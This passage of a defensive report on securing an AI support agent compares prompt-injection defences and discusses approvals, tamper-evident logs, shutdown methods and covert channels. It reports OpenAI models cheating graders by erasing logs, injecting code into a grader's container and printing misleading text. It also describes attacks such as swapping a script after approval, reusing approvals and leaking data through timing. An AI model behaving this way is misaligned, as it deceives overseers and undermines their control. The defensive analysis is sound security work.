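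A monitor that must decide at once can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation is already visible in the events so far. A monitor that can hold an effect and release it later can also use evidence that arrives in the meantime. It must still decide before the effect becomes irreversible, so KAIROS would have to decide about Dana's refund before the payment service received it.

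With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. With no attack, the protected agent completed 85.1% of tasks, about the same as the undefended agent's 82.7%. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict setting that refused everything KAIROS would have deferred. Attack success barely changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. On this benchmark, the rules provided nearly all of the security, and deferral let the agent complete about twice as many tasks.

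Deferral helped less with open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent must keep revising its plan, KAIROS completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Tasks kept 90% of their usefulness when they continued past one held effect, and 62% when they continued past two or more.

These benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so they have no machine boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues instead used an adapter that passed each tool call to KAIROS, including the tool's name and arguments. At a real boundary, KAIROS would receive only a file path or a network request and would probably have to defer more often. The success rates come from these simulations, although the delay of about two milliseconds per file operation was measured on a real virtual machine.

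### Comparing the test results

Like FIDES, the design in *Trident* hides untrusted text from its planner. It also has a separate model write the rules before the agent reads any of that text. The table compares it with the other designs on AgentDojo. Both sets of tests used GPT-4.1, and "tasks" means tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Hempel and colleagues: attacks succeeded | Tasks | *Trident*: attacks succeeded | Tasks |
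|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 34.1% | 82.5% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 4.6% | 76.3% |
| FIDES | Not tested | Not tested | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trident | Not tested | Not tested | 0.1% | 68.0% |

The two sets of tests got quite different results with the same benchmark and model, even with no defence. With Progent in place, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time in one set and 4.6% in the other, compared with 1.0% in its developers' own tests with GPT-4o. The set-ups differed, for instance in how they handled approval requests, so the shop shouldn't give much weight to a gap of a few points. Both comparisons also come from teams testing their own design against others.

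CaMeL's figures of 38.0% and 42.3% are far below the 77% it reached with o3, so a buyer should ask for results with the model the shop plans to use.

A bigger problem is that AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set, and most are older than the defences. Narisetty and colleagues reran Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one handwritten attack on a weak model, and they didn't try automated methods that search for stronger attacks.

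Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS against an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds. The attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who knew the rules might do better.

AgentDojo has also become too easy for some models. In *Trident*'s tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence, so the benchmark couldn't show whether a defence made that model safer. On ReplanInject, 12.9% of attacks on the same undefended model succeeded. Almost every support ticket requires the agent to read something before it can choose its actions, but only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do.

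### Three adversaries

The designs also differ in how well they protect against a misaligned model and against a deceived user, like the Anthropic employee with the emailed prompt.

| Design | Instructions planted in text | A deceived user | A misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Blocks calls outside the current rules, but not harmful calls within them | A bad request can produce bad rules, and a careless approval can widen them | Rules fixed by a person hold. Rules that the model writes may be too broad |
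| FIDES | Blocks guarded actions that untrusted text could steer, and direct leaks. Indirect leaks remain | Treats the user's text as trusted, including anything pasted in | Assumes a trusted model. The model's own harmful ideas get a trusted label |
| CaMeL | Stops planted text from adding steps. Some side channels remain | Builds its program from the user's request, harmful or not | Depends on the planner, which can write a harmful program that obeys the data rules |
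| KAIROS | Holds doubtful effects, but the rules or the deciding model may release a bad one | Treats the user and the task as trusted | Only confinement holds |
| Trident | Limits every call to what the administrator's rules allow | A persuaded user can approve anything that those rules allow | The administrator's rules hold, but a model writes the narrower rules for each task |

The experiments above all used planted instructions, so most entries in the last column are inferred from the designs rather than tested. KAIROS recognizes trusted and secret values by matching their text, so a misaligned model can defeat its authorization by rewriting them. A rule that forbids all traffic to a certain address would still hold because it doesn't depend on such matching.

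The shop's refund rule would also hold. A misaligned model could refund every eligible order as fast as the limits allow, but it couldn't pay out €60 at once or refund an order twice. A reply rule based on FIDES's labels would also stop the model from emailing a staff note to Dana, provided the software combines the labels of everything the model has read. The reply rule wouldn't stop the model from replying with a harmful lie.

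### What a formal proof adds

A test can show that a monitor stopped the attacks that someone tried. A proof can cover every attack, provided its assumptions are true. *Trident* proves that its agent's permissions always stay within a root policy, a set of rules that an administrator writes before deployment. At every step *t*,

Enabled(*P*ₜ) ⊆ *E*ₜ ⊆ *A*(*P*root).

Enabled(*P*ₜ) is the set of calls that the current task rules allow. *E*ₜ is the set of calls that the rules written so far cover, including permissions that aren't active yet. *A*(*P*root) is the set of calls that the root policy allows. Suppose the shop's root policy caps refunds at €50, and the rules for Dana's ticket cap them at €40. A staff member could approve a €45 refund during the task, but nobody could approve a €60 refund.

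Since the Lean proof doesn't rely on the models, the root policy should hold even if all of them are misaligned. The proof does make five assumptions about the rest of the system:

- **C1, mediation and isolation.** Every tool call passes through the monitor, each model receives only its intended input, and nothing can change a call between the check and its execution.
- **C2, declared dependencies.** Each tool's description correctly lists everything that the tool may read, select or change.
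- **C3, storage and structure.** The system passes these dependencies on to every value derived from the data, and treats unknown ones as untrusted.
- **C4, policy and approval.** The root policy stays fixed during the task, the solver that compares rules is correct, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
- **C5, logical execution.** Actions run one at a time, and every call that the monitor allows finishes successfully.

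The shop could easily violate C5. If the payment service issues a refund but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the monitor may be unable to determine whether to count the refund. Somebody has to check the shop's tools against these assumptions, since Lean can't. *Trident* also verifies selected parts of the monitor's Python code, including those that enforce the rules, to narrow the gap between the formal model and the running program.

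Trident also limits how much untrusted text can influence the plan. The planner gets information about the text only through answers chosen from a fixed number of options, and the monitor counts the bits each answer can carry. It allows at most β bits from answers and σ bits from reports of whether actions succeeded. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions. With both budgets at zero, planted text can't change the sequence.

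In practice the bound is loose. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for results, which allows 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) sequences. Even one bit can cause harm if the rules allow both a good action and a bad one, and that bit determines which the agent takes. A misaligned planner could also satisfy the bound by doing the same harmful thing in every run.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) gives computer-checked definitions that apply to a range of defences. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker who can use it to tell two secrets apart could always do the same with the reference agent. For example, if an assistant's job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting,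 sending the calendar is not a new leak, but adding a password reset code to the message is.

Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, when it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a follow-up that also covers harmful changes and includes a support desk among its examples, likewise requires the tools to be gone before the first untrusted read. The first thing the support agent reads is a ticket, so it would lose the refund tool before it could refund anyone. It would still meet the definition, as would an agent whose monitor refuses every call.

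A user's approval can let the agent use a tool later, but its safety depends on exactly what the approval permits. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the approval permits the agent's next email, whatever it contains. An injected instruction gets the agent to send private data first, which uses up the approval. If the approval permits only the exact reply, the private data can't go out, but an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the data happened to match the approved text.

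Dongol's result applies to agents that follow a plan made before they read untrusted text, and it assumes that the planner is correct. It doesn't cover the support agent as this report has described it, because that agent's model chooses every call. It also excludes models whose misbehavior depends on a secret or on the monitor's responses, and a misaligned model could well behave this way.

There are also seven assumptions about the deployment. Trusted software must run the plan, and every tool call and every read of untrusted text must go through the monitor. Attackers must not be able to observe refusals or the agent's internal steps. A new session must erase everything the model retained from earlier untrusted text, and attackers must not be able to write to sources the system trusts. For example, if the support agent kept a memory file across tickets, Dana's white text could reappear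 in another customer's session.

### Who writes the rules

The support agent's duties are narrow enough for a person to write its rules by hand. This takes time, and the person may forget a case, but the shop can read and test the rules before the agent starts. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% with model-written rules and to 0% with handwritten ones.

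When a model writes the rules, as one does in Progent for a general assistant, the shop can no longer be sure that they match what it wants. A solver can prove that one set of rules is narrower than another, but it can't determine whether a €40 refund is right for Dana. A misaligned model can write rules as broad as the system accepts.

Security also depends on what the model has read before it writes the rules. Planted text can influence Progent's rule updates. *Trident* tested Progent on ReplanInject with every update approved, and between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Trident's own rule-writing model never reads untrusted text, and 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded when every approval request was granted.

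*Trident* also tested replacing the handwritten root policies with a generic one that allowed every read and left every change to the task rules or an approval. With GPT-4.1, and again with every approval request granted, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. Handwritten root policies made little difference to the average result, but they limit the damage when a person approves something they shouldn't.

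A model can also decide the hard cases, as in KAIROS, but like any reviewing model, it can be persuaded. In Hempel and colleagues' adaptive tests, the successful attacks targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. The deciding model treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's. If the shop used the same model to act and to decide, a misaligned model would be reviewing its own actions.

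KAIROS limits this risk because the deciding model can't override the operator's refusals. Hempel and colleagues left such refusals out of their tests so that the results wouldn't depend on knowing the attacks in advance, but the shop has no reason to do the same. It can refuse outright all refunds over €50 and all changes to build scripts, and let a model decide only cases where it could tolerate a wrong answer, such as whether to send Dana a €10 voucher.

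## Approval, records and shutdown outside the agent's control

Some decisions are too varied for a fixed rule and too consequential to leave to a model, so a person has to make them. That person also needs reliable records of what the agent did and a way to stop it. Approvals, records and stop commands all pass through some channel, and an agent with access to that channel may be able to forge or block them.

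American long-distance telephone lines once had this weakness, because the exchanges controlled them with tones sent over the same circuit as the callers' voices. A steady tone of 2,600 hertz marked a line as free. In the 1960s, hobbyists found they could call a toll-free number and play that tone into the handset. The distant exchange reacted as if they had hung up, and it waited for the tones that would route the next call. The hobbyists played those too, and reached other numbers while the billing equipment still recorded a free call.

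Telephone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate data network, which callers couldn't reach by making sounds. But a separate channel still has to check who is sending commands. The telephone companies' network accepted them from any company connected to it, and criminals with access have used it to redirect text messages containing banking codes.

A language model receives its operator's instructions, customers' tickets and the results of its tools as one stream of text. If a support worker approves a refund by writing "approved" in the ticket, a customer can write the same word. An out-of-band channel carries approvals, records or commands over a path that the agent can't write to or block. With such a channel, the agent can trigger an approval request but can't word or answer it.

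### What the approver sees

The shop's refund tool currently refuses anything over €50. Suppose the shop decides to send those requests to a member of staff instead, and the agent asks to refund €180 on order 4502. The approval screen could show either of these:

- The agent's summary: "Parcel lost in transit, courier has confirmed. Customer is owed €180."
- The refund tool's description: "Pay €180 to the card that paid for order 4502. Courier's record: delivered 6 November, signed for. Earlier refunds to this customer: three since September."

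An approver who sees only the agent's summary of a refund will probably approve it. The refund tool therefore builds its own description from the request it is about to carry out and the shop's records, so the description stays accurate whatever the model outputs. The agent's explanation can appear underneath, labeled as the agent's, because it may help and the approver can compare it with the facts.

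An accurate description is no use if the approver can't understand it, as when office staff have to approve shell commands. The refund tool avoids this problem because it does only one thing, which anyone on the support desk can understand.

The system also has to carry out exactly what the person approved. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that checks an agent's actions on a Windows computer and found two gaps. In one, the first version confirmed that the description of an approved action hadn't changed but didn't check the file that would run. An agent could get a harmless script approved, swap its contents and run the replacement. In two of seven tests, this deleted a decoy file. Jing then changed the system to hash the file's exact bytes at approval and check the hash again just before running them. After that change, none of the seven ran.

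The second gap was that an agent could reuse an old approval. The system blocked only 77.8% of such attempts until Jing made each approval valid for one use, which raised the figure to 100%. If the shop approves a €180 refund, the approval should cover only one refund of that amount on that order.

Staff should answer approval requests on a phone or computer that the agent can't operate, under a login it can't use. Otherwise, an agent that operates a computer through its screen could click "approve" in any window on that computer, and an agent that reads the support inbox could follow an approval link sent there. The device should also display the request. If a support worker reads the request on the agent's computer and only confirms it on a phone, the agent could show one refund and submit another.

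Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. In Jing's system, an unanswered request counts as refused after a fixed time. For the shop, a large refund requested at 3 a.m. can wait until morning. If the request expires, the agent or a member of staff can submit it again.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. This is approval fatigue. If users took no account at all of what a prompt contained, harmful requests would pass as often as any others:

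P(approved | harmful) = P(approved) = 0.93.

If each harmful request had an independent 7% chance of being rejected, an attacker who got two onto the approval screen would have a 99.5% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.07² ≈ 0.995).

Careful users would also approve most prompts if most were harmless, so the 93% figure doesn't show that users are this careless. The overall rate is almost useless for judging how well users catch harmful prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful. Users who refuse every harmful prompt and approve 93.1% of the rest have an overall approval rate of 93.0%, the same as users who approve every harmful prompt and 93.0% of the rest.

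The shop can test its staff by planting harmful requests that the refund tool will discard even if staff approve them. If staff refuse 20 out of 20 planted requests, they could still be missing up to 14% of harmful requests, at 95% confidence and assuming the tests are independent. Lowering that upper limit below 5% takes about 60 refusals in a row.

Asking people for approval less often gives them more time for each request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. With that reduction, someone who spends 20 minutes a day on 100 prompts would have 16 to review, and 75 seconds for each instead of 12. Anthropic's figure measures only the number of prompts, not whether people judged the remaining ones better.

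Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works, which seems to be their way of coping. This wouldn't help the shop overnight, because it requires a skilled person who is watching and notices when the agent goes off course. Anthropic expects such supervision to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

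### Which actions deserve a person

An action should require a person's approval if a mistake could cause harm that the shop can neither undo nor tolerate, no rule can separate good requests from bad, and the person can tell them apart using facts the agent didn't supply. If a rule can separate them, the shop should write that rule instead. If the shop can cap or reverse the harm, it should do that. If the person can't tell good requests from bad, asking only adds a delay, so the shop should forbid the action or change the task.

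| Action | Can the shop undo or afford a mistake? | Can a rule decide? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to €50 | Yes, because of the caps | Enough to limit the loss | Let the rules decide |
| Refund over €50 | Not if there are many | Not whether the complaint is true | Ask a person, showing the courier's record |
| Change to a help page | The page, yes, but not the harm to a customer who has already called a false number | No | Ask a person once a day, showing the exact changes |
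| Reply about a recalled product | No | It can find orders that include one, but can't judge the advice | Ask a person |
| Other replies | Usually | It can limit who may read the contents | Let the rules decide and check a sample |
| Change to a build script | No | Yes, because the agent never needs to make one | Refuse |

For ordinary mistakes, the shop can estimate when a review pays for itself. Suppose one large refund in 200 is wrong, staff catch 60% of those, and a two-minute review costs €1 in wages. Reviewing a refund worth *L* then saves 0.005 × 0.6 × *L* on average, which exceeds €1 when *L* is above about €333.

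An attacker would change the first number, since every request from a hijacked agent could be wrong. The shop might therefore require approval for amounts well below €333. It should also limit how much money approvals can release in a day, so that a tired approver could cost it no more than that limit each day.

### Records the agent can't rewrite

Suppose the agent ends the night by reporting that it answered 61 tickets and issued nine refunds, but the payment service's own list has 14 refunds. The payment service is unlikely to have listed five refunds that never happened, whereas an adversary who chose the model's outputs could put any number in the agent's report.

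| Record | Who writes it | What a hostile model could do to it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The model | Write anything | Whatever the model omits |
| List of tool calls | The harness | Nothing, if the model's commands can't reach the harness's files | What a script did after the agent started it |
| Requests and approvals | The broker and the refund tool | Add requests, but not hide any | Work inside the virtual machine |
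| List of payments | The payment service | Add refunds, which the list will show | Why each refund happened |

The agent's summary may still be the quickest way to learn why it did something, but the shop shouldn't rely on that summary to find out what the agent did.

The other records need a home outside the agent's reach. Append-only storage lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. The shop should keep it on a separate machine, under an account that can't also run the agent or change its rules. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash of everything before it:

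*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where *H* is the function that computes the hash. If someone alters entry 300, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to another place.

A chain like this can't reveal an entry that never reached the log. Jing's system lost entries even without an attacker, because several programs wrote to the log at the same moment. With two programs writing at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. Letting only one program write at a time eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them.

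OpenAI's July 2026 incident provides some evidence that separate logs can withstand deliberate tampering. The models involved sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. They abused context compaction (which condenses earlier text when it grows too long), injected malicious code into the grader's container, and printed text designed to mislead the grader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

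This is encouraging, but it covers only what OpenAI observed. The models described their attempts very openly in their reasoning, which presumably made the attempts easier to find. A model that altered a log successfully without mentioning it in its reasoning might not appear in OpenAI's count. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, so the logs that people read may not have been tested much.

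Even a complete and accurate log may contain nothing that looks wrong. Anthropic points out that if planted text gets an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. The shop should therefore store what the agent read as well as what it did. An investigator can then trace a strange refund to the ticket that caused it, though the money may be gone by then.

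### Four ways to stop an agent

There are several ways to shut down an agent, and each leaves something running.

| Method | What has to work | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to stop | The model reads the message and complies | All of the agent's work, if the model cooperates | All of it, if the model doesn't |
| End the agent's process | The host's control over that process | New decisions by the model | Background scripts, scheduled jobs, other agents it started, and requests already in a queue |
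| Revoke its tokens | The broker and each service's own checks | New requests with those tokens | Code inside the virtual machine, queued requests, and anything using another key or a token that still works |
| Cut its network | Network controls on the host | Traffic to and from the virtual machine | Local code, including a script that is deleting files, and jobs already handed to other services |

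Asking an agent to stop is worth trying when nothing urgent is wrong, because a cooperative agent can finish its reply and leave its work in order. But the request reaches the model as text, so an adversary who controlled the model's outputs could ignore it.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, bars the company's own models from resisting shutdown, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. If training on the code works, models will comply more reliably when asked to stop, but this safeguard still depends on the model behaving well.

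In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorized person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, without relying on the model (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He would treat every advanced model as an insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and would use controls outside the model to limit what it can reach and do. A company that adopts this principle still has to decide what a shutdown will cut off.

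The shop can prepare a single command that does the following from outside the virtual machine:

1. The broker refuses all further requests from the agent, and the refund tool discards any that are waiting.
2. The host cuts the virtual machine's network connection.
3. The host pauses the virtual machine, which freezes background scripts as well as the agent and preserves its memory for investigators. If the harness runs on the host, the command ends that process too.
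4. The token issuer revokes the agent's tokens, and the shop's other systems cancel any jobs or agents that this one started.

The broker comes first because it stops the refunds, which cost the most per minute. The logs should leave the machine by a separate route so that cutting the network does not also cut off the record of what happened.

A stop can also arrive halfway through a task, after the agent has paid Dana's refund but before it has updated the ticket. If the agent restarts and tries again, the refund tool checks what Dana has already received and rejects the request. Other actions need similar protection, because staff will hesitate to use an emergency stop if it might leave records or payments in a wrong state. One way to protect them is to give every request a unique number, so that the receiving service can ignore repeats.

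A stop command doesn't work if it never arrives. The shop can avoid relying on one by having a controller outside the agent's environment give the agent permission to act for five minutes at a time. To stop the agent, the controller doesn't renew the permission. The agent also stops within five minutes if the controller crashes or the connection breaks. The disadvantage is that a fault in the controller can halt the support desk when nothing is wrong with the agent.

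### How long it takes people to respond

When a monitor detects concerning behaviour, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second limit makes pausing the default when people are unsure. Before the July incident, responders investigated an alert about the agents and advised that the run didn't need to stop. Under this limit, they would have had to establish that the alert was false.

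If the two limits run one after the other, an hour could pass between the monitor's finding and the pause. With one €50 refund every three minutes, the shop could lose

€50 × ⌈60/3⌉ = €1,000

in that hour, twice its worst case with a 30-minute response. That excludes the time before the monitor notices anything.

These limits are targets for people, who may be asleep or busy. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short period. The company is also developing tools that would let responders halt evaluations across OpenAI by workload, type of agent or task. If a problem affected many runs at once, nobody would have to find and stop each one.

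The clock starts only when something raises an alert. OpenAI's limits apply to alerts from monitors of a model's reasoning and actions, and a model that hides its intentions well might never trigger one. The shop can add an alarm that depends only on counts outside the agent's control, such as one that goes off after more than eight refunds in an hour. A misaligned model could avoid the alarm by staying below that threshold, but doing so would limit the loss.

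An automatic stop also lets outsiders cause trouble. If a burst of refund requests shuts down the support desk, a prankster can trigger the shutdown by sending a burst of complaints. For this alarm, the shop could stop only refunds and let the agent keep answering questions until someone wakes up. It could reserve the full stop for alarms that should never go off, such as one for an attempt to connect to a forbidden address.

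### Dividing the work among four roles

Approval, enforcement and records protect the shop better if no single component controls all of them. Accountants call this separation of duties: nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. Jing's system applies the principle to agents by dividing the work among four roles. At the shop, they would handle a refund like this:

1. The planner, which is the agent, proposes a €40 refund on order 4417. It has no way to pay.
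2. The rule check allows the proposal, refuses it or sends it to a person. It doesn't hold the payment key.
3. The executor has the key. It checks that an unused approval exists for exactly this refund, pays, and records that it has used the approval.
4. The auditor compares the approvals with the payment service's list each night and reports any payment without an approval, or any approval without a payment. It can't change either list.

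If the agent finds a way to pay without approval, the auditor should discover it by the next morning. Separating these roles gives little protection if one administrator's password is enough to change the rules, run the executor and edit the log, because anyone who steals it can do all three.

Jing assumed the agent itself was the adversary, either because an outsider had hijacked it or because it pursued harmful goals of its own. The agent could output anything, but it couldn't change the rules, the rule check or the log. The main test used 117 commands that disguised a forbidden action, for instance by abbreviating a file name, going through a link or switching to another programming language.

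| Configuration | Disguised commands that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No checks | 115 of 117 (98.3%) |
| Rule check on the text of each command | 51 (43.6%) |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) |

The four roles alone still let almost a third of the attempts through, mostly because rules about the text of a command can miss the same command written in a new way. The sandbox blocked another 27 attempts by restricting what the commands could do, however the agent had written them. These counts treat every request for human approval as granted, so an attentive approver might have stopped more.

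Checking the exact bytes before execution didn't change these numbers, because it addresses a different attack. In 31 tests where the agent changed an action after approval or misused an approval, the byte check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

Jing also tried simply telling three language models to require approval before anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. Jing again counted a request for confirmation as permission, so these figures show what happens when nobody reads the requests. Each model often changed its answer when given the same case five times.

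The full system also blocked six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). All six passed the rule check, but the sandbox then blocked them because the rules allowed work in a temporary folder and the sandbox did not. Making the two lists of allowed folders match should recover some of this work.

The 7.7% figure comes partly from a simulation, since Jing predicted what the sandbox would do instead of running every command in it. When Jing ran 94 of the commands for real, 66 gave a usable test of the sandbox, and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation had also predicted five successes among these commands, but they were five different ones, so the similar rates don't show that its predictions were reliable. In one of the real successes, a command escaped the sandbox by deleting a decoy file on another drive, because the sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace only on the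 drive that held the workspace.

Testing also uncovered four faults in the system that no design review had found. One fault made two of the system's branches fail every time. Because the system treated each failure as a refusal, the fault made it look stricter and therefore safer. The shop should test both that its system still pays legitimate refunds and that it refuses bad ones.

Jing ran everything on one Windows computer and didn't test whether an agent could persuade a person to grant it wider access. The study also leaves out agents working together, which could undo the separation entirely. According to an industry analysis Jing quotes, agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Constantin reports that Nadella's principles also rule out letting any model check its own work. If the shop makes a second agent the approver and both agents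 run on the same model, a misaligned model would hold two of the four roles.

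## Judging work that passes every access check

With four separate roles, the shop can make sure that the change a person approved is the change that goes live. It still can't be sure that the change is a good one. Suppose the support agent makes two edits one night, both in files it may edit:

- It rewrites the page on product recalls, which now tells customers they can keep using a recalled phone charger if they unplug it at night. The advice is wrong, because the charger can catch fire whenever it is plugged in.
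- It tidies the small program on the returns page that calculates the last day for sending a parcel back, 30 days after delivery. The new version is right for every delivery date except 29 February.

Neither edit uses a key, contacts a forbidden address or breaks a rule. A member of staff will see the exact changes in the morning, but may not know what the recall notice says and probably won't test 29 February. Every boundary has this limit, because an agent can do harm through the work it has to do.

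### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) imagines a customer who needs to run someone else's program without trusting it. Even if the program can reach only the data it needs, it can do its job badly or leak that data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program. Bad work at least leaves the customer with wrong output as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no evidence.

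Preventing leaks is called the confinement problem, and it is hard because any permitted output can carry hidden information. In Lampson's example, the program's owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. The program can also use a covert channel, one that was never meant for communication. For instance, it can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can measure the slowdowns. Lampson pointed out that such a channel can carry data reliably however faint the effect, though perhaps very slowly.

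If an outsider can distinguish *n* possible outcomes, one outcome carries at most log₂ *n* bits. The shop can use this to estimate what its agent could hide:

| What a customer can observe | Most it can carry | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| A reply in free text | As much as fits in the text | Offer 16 standard replies, which leaves 4 bits |
| A refund of €0.01 to €50.00 | log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits | Have the refund tool work out the amount, which leaves none |
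| The minute at which a reply arrives | log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits | Send replies on the hour, which leaves only the choice of hour |
| Whether a refund arrives at all | 1 bit | Nothing, unless fixed rules make the decision |

The second fix, which Lampson proposed himself, is to let the customer determine the bill and the program's owner reject the job if they disagree with it. He thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more. A program that never called any other program couldn't leak anything, but he considered that rule impractical, and it would prevent a support agent from answering anyone.

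Small leaks also add up. A thousand standard replies that each leak 4 bits can carry 500 bytes, enough for two customers' names and addresses at 200 bytes per customer. Covert channels are a weak point of current designs too, and Hempel and colleagues exclude them from what KAIROS protects against.

The shop has more control over the information the agent has. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. The shop meets this requirement by starting a fresh session for each ticket, and it limits the session to that customer's orders. The agent therefore has almost no information belonging to anyone else that it could hide in a reply.

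### When someone outside acts on the output

A harmful file does nothing while it sits unopened in the agent's virtual machine. It becomes dangerous when a program or person outside acts on it, because that program or person has rights that the agent lacks. A script in a help page runs in customers' browsers. If the agent exports a list of refunds and a "name" in it starts with an equals sign, a spreadsheet program may treat the name as a formula on the accountant's computer. A staff member who reads a note that the courier has confirmed a loss may make a payment that the agent couldn't.

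Under another of Lampson's rules, if a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Handing over a file can have much the same effect as a call, so the shop should treat every file the agent writes as if a stranger had uploaded it:

1. Ask for the plainest format that will do the job. If the agent writes help pages as plain text and the shop's own software turns them into web pages, that software can display any script as text instead of running it.
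2. Refuse files that don't fit the format, since a program that tries to repair them may produce something nobody expected.
3. Give any code that has to run as few rights as possible. Websites already isolate other companies' content in sandboxed frames, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, and the returns calculator could run in one.
4. Keep a provenance label on the file, so that a program or agent that reads it next month also treats it as untrusted.

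Mathematicians now take similar care with AI-written proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language. Building a Lean proof can run arbitrary code, so the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category. It recommends Lean's *Comparator*, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data and checks the data outside the sandbox. The tool's documentation warns users not to compile the untrusted file beforehand, because the file might alter the statement that the tool will compare it with.

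Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, describes the same precaution. Anthropic had asked the blogger to look at 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger sandboxed the code before trying to compile it, because the code could in theory have deleted every file on the machine.

### Proofs that a program can check

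Certifying a program, Lampson's one exception, has become practical for some kinds of work. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, from 1997, sets out how a computer can safely run a program from a source it doesn't trust:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
2. The supplier writes the program. A fixed procedure turns the program and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
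3. The supplier finds a proof and sends it with the program.
4. The owner's computer derives the formula again from the program it received, checks the proof and runs the program.

Checking a proof is quick, even though finding one can be hard, and the computer has to check it only once. If somebody alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the method to programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, where a fault could crash the machine.

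Proof-carrying code passes the adversary test, since the owner has to trust only the checker and the policy. But the proof shows only that the code follows the policy. In Necula's main example, a program adds up a list of numbers. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and to return an integer, so a program that always returned zero would also satisfy the policy.

The same method now works on a large scale. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), Alpöge developed the proof with Claude, and it still lacks a complete human explanation. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read carefully.

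Nobody had to read them. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they certified the proof within about a day:

- Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
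- Several proof checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted the export.

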